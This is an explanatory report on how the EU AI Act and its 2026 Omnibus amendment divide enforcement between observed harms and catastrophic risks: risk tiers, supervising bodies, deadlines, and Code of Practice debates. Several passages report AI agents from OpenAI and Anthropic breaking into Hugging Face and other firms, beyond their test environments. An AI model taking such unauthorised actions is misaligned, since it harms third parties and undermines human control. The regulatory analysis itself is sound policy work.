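# How Tiered AI Regulation Divides Enforcement Between Observed Harms and Catastrophic Risks

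## What is being divided, and who divides it?

Tiered AI regulation sorts AI systems and models into risk tiers and attaches heavier duties to the tiers that legislators consider more dangerous. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The modest number of officials who enforce it cannot investigate every product on the market, so they often have to choose between focusing on damage that AI has already done and on disasters that it might one day cause.

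Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks down women who took time out to raise children. An investigator can identify and count those women, compare their scores with the scores of men with similar careers, and order the company to repair the product. Now suppose a different company has trained a very capable general model, and its testers suspect the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has died, so no victim will file a complaint, and an investigator has to work out from tests and scenarios how likely a disaster is and whether the company's precautions would prevent it. The AI Act covers both cases, and an official who spends a month on the weapon scenario cannot spend that month on the job applicants.

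The damage to the applicants is an *observed harm*, meaning harm that has already happened and that someone can document, count or at least credibly allege. The weapon scenario is a *projected risk*, meaning harm that has not yet happened on the feared scale and that people infer from capabilities, trends or models of how it could occur. A projected risk is a *catastrophic risk* when the feared outcome is mass death, very large economic loss or irreversible loss of human control over AI. The officials must divide their *enforcement attention*, which is the staff time, technical testing, legal effort and political backing they can devote to cases.

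Under *risk-based regulation*, a regulator ranks firms or activities by the danger they pose to its objectives and spends its time accordingly. The idea is older than AI law. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers thought that over-regulation was holding industry back and wanted to send limited resources where they were most needed. Fry lists five tasks that any such regulator faces, taken from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The regulator must decide to whom or to what a risk exists, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into a category, and link the categories to institutions and resources.

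In European meat inspection, one of Fry's examples, the people at risk are consumers, the danger is food poisoning, and inspectors can measure it by looking for bacteria such as salmonella. The dangers of AI are harder to measure. Fry argues that some AI technologies do not pose risks in the strict sense at all, because nobody can calculate either the probability or the size of the bad outcome. If Fry is right, then for those technologies the last task on the list, allocating resources, depends on a ranking that nobody can compute, and legislators and officials have to use their judgment instead.

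### The tiers for systems and the track for models

The AI Act has separate rules for systems and for models. A model is the trained component underneath, and a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that screens CVs. Systems fall into four levels of risk, which *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists as unacceptable, high, transparency and minimal.

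Practices that pose an unacceptable risk are banned. Fry's list of them includes social scoring, building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images, and inferring people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. In July 2026 legislators added two more bans through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually known as the AI Omnibus. One concerns systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material.

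Both new bans cover more than tools built to make such material. A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, also breaks the law if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer, a person or organisation that uses a system, breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making the material.

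The high-risk tier contains most of the Act's detailed duties. It covers AI for listed uses, including hiring, education, credit, essential services, law enforcement, border control, the courts and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, providers must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. They must also run a risk management process throughout the system's life and, after the sale, report serious incidents, which the Act defines as events that cause certain kinds of grave harm.

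Duties in the transparency tier are much lighter. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that chatbots must disclose that they are AI, deepfakes must be labeled, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Minimal-risk systems have no special duties.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. All providers of these models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An upper level covers models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Marcelin explains that a model enters this level by reaching a defined capability threshold or because the European Commission designates it, and that its provider must then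 evaluate the model and assess its risks. The Commission's examples of systemic risk are incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, loss of human control over AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and threats to fundamental rights. Some of these would be catastrophes in the sense defined above, but a model that manipulates voters on a large scale could pose a systemic risk without killing anyone.

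Legislators sorted systems by what people use them for and models largely by what they can do. Neither test depends on whether anyone has yet suffered harm. Readers who assume that the system tiers cover harms that have already happened and the model track covers catastrophes will therefore be wrong often enough to cause problems.

AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a water supply, belongs to the high-risk tier because a failure could endanger lives. It would belong there even if no such system had ever failed. The harm is projected, and in an extreme case catastrophic, yet these systems share a tier with the hiring software.

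Observed harms also turn up on the track that people associate with hypothetical ones. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that by October the EU's AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such conduct. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The break-ins are observed harms because they have already happened and had victims. They are also evidence about a projected risk, since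 investigators can learn something about large-scale loss of control from a model that leaves its test environment on a small scale. An official who works on the case is therefore working on both kinds of harm at once, and the hours spent on it cannot be neatly divided between them.

### Who enforces what

Three kinds of public body enforce the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems once they are on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, covers the systems that EU institutions and agencies use.

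The original design gave national authorities most of the enforcement work on systems. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that enforcement could therefore vary between countries. The AI Omnibus moved part of that work to Brussels by giving the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of systems.

One group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company, or another company in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the model. A chatbot that a model developer sells under its own name is the obvious case. Legislators carved out four exceptions, which remain with national authorities:

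- systems related to products under the EU product laws that the Act lists, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The other group consists of systems that are very large online platforms or search engines, or are integrated into one. The EU designates these services under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The four exceptions do not apply to this group. Oversight starts with the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of the platform, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

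In the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the European Union argued that the change was coherent because the Commission already supervised the models and the platforms. It also cited the capacity of very large platforms to cause "complex and large societal harms".

The division can look arbitrary in particular cases. If a small software firm builds the biased hiring tool on a model licensed from another company, the case belongs to a national authority. If the model's developer builds the same tool, the case belongs to the AI Office, because hiring is not among the exceptions. An employer that only uses the tool answers to its national authority either way, unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. If the developer sells a system for controlling a power grid, the national authority oversees it, even though a grid failure resembles the disasters that the AI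 Office watches for on the model track much more than a hiring decision does.

The AI Office therefore now handles both kinds of case. It is responsible for biological weapons risk and loss of control, and it is also the only supervisor of many consumer products and deals with the complaints about them. The Omnibus requires that the office be given adequate resources, but it makes this duty subject to the ordinary EU budget procedure and sets no figure.

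National authorities can still press for action on systems they no longer supervise. An authority with "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach may ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The request must set out the facts, the rules at issue and the grounds for suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, stating either that it intends to use its powers or why it does not. A national authority that believes a popular chatbot is harming people in its country can therefore demand an explanation for inaction, but the Omnibus gives it no way to compel an investigation.

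If the AI Office takes up a case about a system, it has strong enforcement powers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares them to those of European competition regulators. The AI Office's powers include inspections, binding commitments and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for companies that keep breaking the rules.

### The calendar

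The Act's duties do not all apply at once, and the AI Omnibus changed several of the dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI tools for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
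| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

For a year, therefore, model providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that this adjustment period has ended and that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that these fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to it.

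The high-risk rules for listed uses were due on 2 August 2026, the same day as the powers over models, but the Omnibus pushed them back by sixteen months. The European Union's two main reasons were delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would follow and in setting up the national authorities that would check compliance.

Until December 2027, the maker of the hiring software owes none of the Act's high-risk duties to the applicants whom the software marked down. Even after that date, a system that was already on the market stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Applicants still have some protection in the meantime, because the Omnibus left intact the powers of the national bodies that enforce discrimination law. Under the AI Act, however, an official in December 2026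 can open a case about a model's potential to assist in a biological attack but cannot yet open one about a breach of the high-risk rules in hiring. Legislators, rather than the AI Office or national authorities, created this difference when they set the dates.

The bans of 2 December 2026, by contrast, deal with a harm that already has a long record. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) cites research in which non-consensual pornography makes up as much as 95% of deepfakes online. Companies that breach the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, more than double the maximum for model providers, and national authorities are the main enforcers. On 3 December, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. It was too early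 to judge the national authorities after one day, but these websites give them a place to start.

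## How does the law decide which systems and cases get attention?

The law has criteria that narrow down which cases officials consider, but no rule on which to examine first. For example, an official at the EU's AI Office might have both complaints that a chatbot produces sexual deepfakes and test results suggesting that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the criteria determine which systems and models carry heavy duties, and officials can only enforce duties that a company owes. Others determine which of those companies officials check, and what officials must do when they receive a warning.

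The European Union's AI Omnibus changed the timetable and moved some systems to a different supervisor, but it left most of these criteria unchanged. It does not amend the articles on adding high-risk uses (7), classifying models (51, 52 and Annex XIII), incident reports (73), risky systems (79), complaints (85), expert alerts (90) or powers over models (91 to 93 and 101).

### How a use becomes high-risk

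Legislators wrote the original list of high-risk uses and put it in Annex III of the Act, under eight headings such as employment, education and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use without a new law if it falls under one of those headings and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Only legislators can add a use that fits none of the headings, however dangerous it is.

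*Article 7* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists eleven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it compares the risks. Several concern the system itself: its purpose, how widely people use it or are likely to, what data it processes, and whether a human can override it. Others concern the people affected, including whether they can opt out, how much weaker they are than the organisation using the system, and whether the outcome is easily reversible. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and whether other EU law already deals with the risk.

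One criterion is observed harm. The Commission must consider how far a system's use "has already caused harm" or has raised significant concerns, as shown for example by "reports or documented allegations" submitted to national authorities. Well-documented complaints count as evidence, so the women whom the hiring software marked down would not need to win in court first. The next criterion is the potential extent of the harm, including how many people it could affect, so the Commission may also list a use that has not yet hurt anyone.

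The first yearly review of the list, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), illustrates how officials use these criteria. Besides consulting governments and the public, they sorted 3,791 incidents that a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU law, such as copyright. About 10% involved regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles, and some involved deepfakes without proper labels.

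About 30% of the incidents, more than 1,100, were relevant enough for closer study. Two thirds of those concerned practices that the Act bans or might need to ban, and one third fell under the headings of the high-risk list. Officials limited the analysis to harm that had occurred or had been reasonably likely to occur, so they set aside hypothetical risks.

The Commission treated outside suggestions similarly. One government proposed adding AI that helps decide who gets a driving licence, a firearms licence or a permit to work with explosives. The Commission found "scant evidence" for doing so and chose to keep monitoring. It decided against adding most tools for independent learning, partly because it had found no incidents involving them. Several respondents wanted the critical infrastructure heading to cover more than safety components. The Commission answered that it would monitor how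 widely such systems spread and what harms they cause in practice, though waiting to observe harm is worrying when the infrastructure is a power grid.

A lack of incidents is decent evidence of safety when millions of people have used a product for years. It is much weaker evidence about a new product, or about a failure that would be rare and very large. The monitor also misses incidents because it draws mostly on media coverage. A chatbot that tells a user something terrible makes the news, but a program that ranks some applicants at the bottom often does not, and those applicants may never learn that software was involved. The Commission acknowledged that the data were incomplete and unverified and that many incidents happened outside Europe.

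Still, officials found a gap in the law by looking at past incidents. They saw many cases of sexual deepfakes and concluded that none of the existing bans covered the systems that made them. Legislators were already negotiating the Omnibus, and they adopted the new bans seven weeks after the review.

The Commission has not used Article 7 to add anything to the high-risk list, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article does not apply until 2 December 2027. When it does, the Commission will have what the review describes as "a certain margin of discretion" in applying the criteria, provided that it considers all of them.

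### How a model enters the upper level

The rules for models start from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which Springlex's *Article 51* reproduces. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, security, basic rights or society more broadly. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

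Legislators wrote "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so either harm that has happened or harm that someone can sensibly predict is enough. But the tests for classifying a particular model contain almost nothing about either kind of harm.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, places a model in the upper level if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic additions and multiplications. A processor doing a million billion of these every second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, so developers use thousands of processors at once. The Commission can also place a model in the upper level by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet the capability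 test.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability test, or of learning that it will. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of some specific characteristic. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper level. Because the company has to make the case, officials do not have to prove that a very large model is dangerous before the heavier duties apply.

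The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It must consider the criteria reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests and the model's level of autonomy. Another criterion is the model's impact on the market, which is presumed to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company whose model is designated can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new reasons.

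The listed criteria for designating a model don't include past incidents, though an official might consider them under the general word "impact". By contrast, if the Commission were deciding whether to add a use like hiring to the high-risk list, complaints from rejected applicants would be evidence. The Commission will therefore add uses to the high-risk tier largely on evidence about the past, while models enter the upper level based on a forecast.

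Legislators had a sensible reason for the difference, since a test based on past incidents is useless if the first serious one could be a catastrophe. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Compute is also useful because a company can estimate it before training ends.

The compute threshold may not predict danger well, because a company can train two models with the same amount of compute and protect one of them far better against misuse. In 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a statement that many models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that others could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis'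 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported on an internal note in which the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original threshold.

### Choosing what to check

Classification still leaves national authorities with far more systems than they can examine. They choose among them under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which was written for toys, machinery and other goods but also applies to AI systems. Article 11(3) requires authorities to take a risk-based approach, considering five factors, when they decide which checks to perform, on which products and on what scale.

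Authorities must consider the possible hazards and breaches associated with a product and, where they have the data, how often these occur on the market. Because a hazard only has to be possible, they can take projected risks into account. An authority could, on this basis, inspect software for controlling a power grid before anything had gone wrong.

They must also consider the activities and operations under the company's control. The regulation does not elaborate, but a firm that designs, trains and runs its own system can presumably cause and fix more problems than a firm that only resells one.

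Authorities also consider a company's record of past breaches. This works well for manufacturers they have inspected for decades, but many AI companies are young, and no company can have broken the high-risk rules before those rules apply. For the first few years, authorities will therefore have little evidence of this kind.

Where relevant, market surveillance authorities consider risk profiling by the bodies that control goods entering the EU. Customs officers can stop a container of faulty toys at a port, but hiring software doesn't enter the EU that way.

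Lastly, authorities must consider consumer complaints and information from other authorities, companies, the media and other sources. The hiring software would probably attract more attention this way than the grid software, provided applicants knew about it.

Past breaches, complaints and press reports all depend on somebody having noticed that something went wrong. An authority that added up such signals would spend most of its time on observed harms. Article 11(3) gives the factors no weights, however, so an authority can set priorities differently. The same regulation defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, and a product can present a serious risk even where the effects "are not immediate". An authority could therefore justify ranking the grid software above the hiring software, even though the hiring software has drawn much more criticism. To do this well,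 it would need estimates of probability and severity, which are both hard to get for AI.

The Commission can make the choice more uniform by setting how often authorities must check certain products, but only where authorities have continuously identified specific risks or serious breaches. This power therefore also depends on problems that authorities have already found.

Authorities also work within a national strategy, which Article 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* requires each country to draw up at least every four years and publish in summary. The strategy must cover the available information on products that break the rules, the areas the country has prioritised for enforcement, and the activities planned in those areas. Governments must also consider "possible threats and risks related to emerging technologies", which is the procedure's clearest provision for anticipating future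 risks.

But this invitation is fairly weak, because AI has to compete with every other product sector in the strategy, and a government that mentions emerging technologies need not assign anyone to them. The timing is also awkward. The first strategies were due by 16 July 2022, so a country that used the full four years had to produce its second by July 2026, well before the high-risk rules apply to anything. Unless it revises that strategy early, its priorities until 2030 could be ones it set before it had ever enforced those rules.

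Article 11(3) is about products, but its five factors are relevant to the AI Office's work on chatbots because the Office took on the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority for the systems it now supervises. The Act has no comparable list for models.

### Reports, complaints and alerts

Authorities choose some of their cases and receive others. The Act provides for several kinds of warning, and what officials must do next depends greatly on which kind they receive.

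| Warning | Who sends it | What officials must do |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident with a high-risk system | The provider | Take appropriate measures within seven days |
| Sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk | Any source, including the authority's own checks | Evaluate the system |
| Complaint about a system | Any person or organisation | Take it into account |
| Request about a system that the AI Office supervises | A national authority | Reply within four months |
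| Serious incident with a model in the upper level | The provider | No fixed response |
| Qualified alert about a model | The Scientific Panel | No fixed response |

Serious incidents have the shortest deadlines. The Act, reproduced in full with the 2026 changes marked in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have at most 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

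Discrimination by hiring software can be reportable under Article 73 because EU law protects equal treatment at work. The article does not require providers to report near misses, such as when an engineer stops grid software from causing a blackout. The reports therefore inform officials of harms that have already occurred but give them little early warning of a disaster, except when small accidents happen to precede large ones.

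Once the authority receives the report, it has seven days to act, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. For high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus redirected the reports to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the national authority in the country where the provider is based.

The reporting duty starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it covers only high-risk systems. Under the new calendar, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and it is doubtful that anyone has to file a report before then.

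Article 79 is broader because it applies to any AI system, not only those in the high-risk tier. An authority with "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79* sets out. Under the product regulation, a product presents a risk if it has the potential to cause more harm than is reasonable for its purpose, so the authority need not wait until someone is harmed. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, authorities must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. They can order the company to correct a breach and, if it fails to do so, restrict the system or take it off the market. An authority must evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason, but it decides for itself when its reasons are sufficient.

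Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not a victim. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls such complaints essential to effective enforcement. But Article 85 only requires authorities to take complaints into account and handle them under their own procedures. Complainants have no right to an investigation. The Act separately gives downstream providers, the companies that build systems on someone else's model, a right to complain about breaches by model providers.

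People complain about things that have happened to them or that they can see, so complaints don't cover catastrophes that have not occurred. For models, the Scientific Panel fills part of that gap. Under Article 90, included in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier. The panel must explain its reasons and describe the facts, but it does not have to show that anyone has suffered harm or that a company has broken a rule. The AI Office then decides whether to use its powers, and Article 90 sets no deadline for that decision.

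Article 55 also requires providers of upper-level models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These reports are one of the few formal ways for observed harms to inform the supervision of models.

### What the AI Office can do about a model

If the AI Office is worried about a model, it usually starts by talking to the company. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and the office can use formal powers where dialogue is not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how those powers build on one another.

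Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that the company must already keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For the suspected biological weapons risk, officials would probably want the company's test results and a description of its safeguards.

If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can hire independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model in the upper level to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, even if nobody suspects a breach. The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the company has broken the Act, however, before it can open a formal investigation of an AI system under the new Article 75a.

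Article 93 allows the Commission to require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard is demanding because officials need technical evidence, but they don't need to show that anyone has been injured. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour and avoid a formal finding against them.

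Fines under Article 101 usually come last, but officials need not go through every earlier step. The Commission can fine a company for breaching its underlying duties, ignoring a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation or disobeying an order. The 3% ceiling applies to all of these, so a company could face a large fine for refusing to let evaluators in, whether or not its model turned out to be dangerous.

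### Who decides what comes first?

None of these provisions ranks cases in one tier above cases in another. Neither the tiers' names nor the maximum fines, which are highest for banned practices, oblige anyone to spend more time on a case. The five factors for product checks come closest to a rule on priorities, but they do not cover models. The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to adequate resources but does not reserve any for chatbots or systemic risk.

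Deadlines may lead authorities to handle cases in an order that legislators never chose. Suppose that in 2028 a national authority has one technical expert, an incident report about the hiring software, and a researcher's warning about software that controls a power grid. The report comes with a seven-day deadline. The authority has to act on the warning only if there is sufficient reason to consider the system a risk, and it may need its expert to determine that. The expert will probably work on the hiring case first, even if everyone in the office thinks a grid failure would be far worse.

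The AI Office faces a milder version of the same pressure. The four-month limit would apply to a national authority's request about the chatbot that produces sexual deepfakes, but not to a Scientific Panel alert about the model's biological weapons risk. However, the Office can meet the deadline with a reasoned refusal, which takes much less time than a full investigation.

Cost recovery might also encourage the AI Office to pursue cases about systems. Under the Omnibus, the Office can reclaim the full cost of its supervision, including staff and technology, from a company that has broken the rules for systems, but it recovers nothing if it finds no breach. Any influence will depend on where the recovered money goes. The Omnibus specifies this only for fines, which go to the EU's general budget.

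The law leaves officials a lot of discretion. National authorities decide how to weigh the five factors, which areas to name in their strategies and when a suspicion is strong enough to require an evaluation. The AI Office has even more freedom with models, because it can choose whether to use almost every power it has over them. Christoph points out that it could make supervision routine by sending information requests to all the companies that signed the Code of Practice, the voluntary code for model providers. If it instead waited until something went wrong, even the supervision of projected risks would begin with observed harms.

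The Commission has published one preference about which model providers to scrutinize more closely. According to Christoph, it promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that have signed the Code, while companies that have not can expect more frequent and detailed requests for information. This gives companies a reason to sign and saves officials some work. Although a signature is some evidence that a company will cooperate, it is weak evidence of how dangerous the company's model is.

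## Which risks must makers of the most capable models assess?

The AI Act requires companies with models in the upper level to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves most of those risks to be identified in the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is neither required for compliance nor proof of it. The Code's list of risks is still important because companies that sign plan their testing around it and send the results to the AI Office.

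The AI Office chose independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Many disagreed about whether companies should focus on harms already documented, such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes, or on projected ones, such as biological attacks and loss of control.

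### From six risks to four

The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from November 2024, listed six risks. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, they were: offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

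CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, called this prioritisation "backwards". It expected companies to put the listed risks first, and it saw little evidence that models made biological or cyber attacks much more likely than existing technology did. Researchers had found plenty of bias in existing models, yet discrimination came last on the list, and privacy and sexual abuse imagery were missing. CDT Europe wanted the drafters to add both. It also wanted them to remove the words "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination, partly because companies might otherwise neglect small minorities.

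Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing platform, made a similar argument about resources in *EU AI Act* (2024). It expected that if developers put a lot of effort into remote hazards, risks with better evidence would go under-resourced. It was most worried about unintentional harm from companies that deploy immature products on a huge scale. For example, faulty AI-written code could cause a worldwide outage, as a failure at the security company CrowdStrike had recently done.

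Hugging Face suspected that the drafters had chosen these risks because several large developers already had safety policies about them and would readily agree to the list. That is plausible, but Hugging Face also had an interest in the outcome, since it speaks for many small developers who would struggle to pay for such tests. It conceded that discrimination and hacking were better grounded than the other four risks, but doubted that anyone could measure either well in a model without knowing which product would use it. That doubt weakens the case for simply moving discrimination up the list.

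In 2024 Hugging Face called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model", but in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's own platform. Investigators now have real cases to study, although a break-in falls far short of a permanent loss of control over AI. Hugging Face's point about limited resources is still valid, but loss of control is no longer a good example of a risk without evidence.

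The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out a week after Hugging Face's comments and listed five systemic risks. It moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of control and kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination", with both qualifiers that CDT Europe disliked. It also added a second class of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and failures of critical infrastructure. Signatories would have to consider these when looking for further systemic risks, but would not automatically have to treat them as systemic.

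The drafters also published what they had considered in making their choice, which was whether a harm could happen quickly, set off other harms, be hard to reverse, or result from the actions of a few people. They had also considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk and whether a model developer could assess it. An engineered pandemic fits the first four descriptions well. Discrimination in hiring fits them less well because it builds up over thousands of separate decisions, although researchers have a lot of practice testing models for it.

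In March 2025 the drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed it among "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with privacy and sexual abuse imagery. A company had to assess one of these risks only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and the company could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it.

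| Version | Risks on the compulsory list | Discrimination | Privacy and sexual abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the list | Not on the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | On the list | Additional risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional unless foreseeable and specific | Optional unless foreseeable and specific |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four | Company must consider it | Company must consider them |

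### Why the drafters took discrimination off the list

The drafters gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. They also considered some of the removed risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

The first reason makes some sense. Discrimination does not seem specific to the most capable models, since an old, weak model can discriminate against job applicants. Substantial help with designing a weapon is more likely to require a very capable model.

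CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow. It argued that once a model is in the upper level, its developer should also assess the harm that results from its reach, because a flaw in a widely used model spreads to every product built on it. It noted that legislators had named discrimination and privacy in a recital about systemic risk, and had included breaches of fundamental rights among the serious incidents that model providers must report.

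CDT also made an argument that works even if the narrow reading is right. It cited research in which larger models could understand African American English better yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding holds for today's models, at least one kind of discrimination grows with capability. This argument is stronger than the one about reach, because the definition requires the risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and wide reach alone does not meet that requirement.

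CDT answered the second reason law by law:

- The AI Act's rules on systems do not protect people from every product built on a powerful model, because many products fall outside the tiers with special duties. Even the maker of a high-risk system must deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information, and it usually cannot change the underlying model.
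- The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, applies to some models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. They had left it largely to developers to choose their own precautions.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many model developers do not run one.
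- The Digital Markets Act covers large "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights at all.

Suppose a small firm builds the hiring software on a model licensed from a large developer, and the bias comes from the model. The firm can compare women's and men's scores, correct the ranking or switch to another model, so CDT probably goes too far when it suggests that the rules on systems would not capture such a risk. But the firm can't retrain the model, and the third draft did not require the developer to tell the firm how it had looked for bias in the training data. The small firm would be responsible for a problem that the large developer could diagnose much more easily.

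Legislators later postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, which weakened the claim that other parts of the Act already dealt with discrimination in hiring. But they also banned AI tools for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, which filled much of the gap that CDT had found for those harms.

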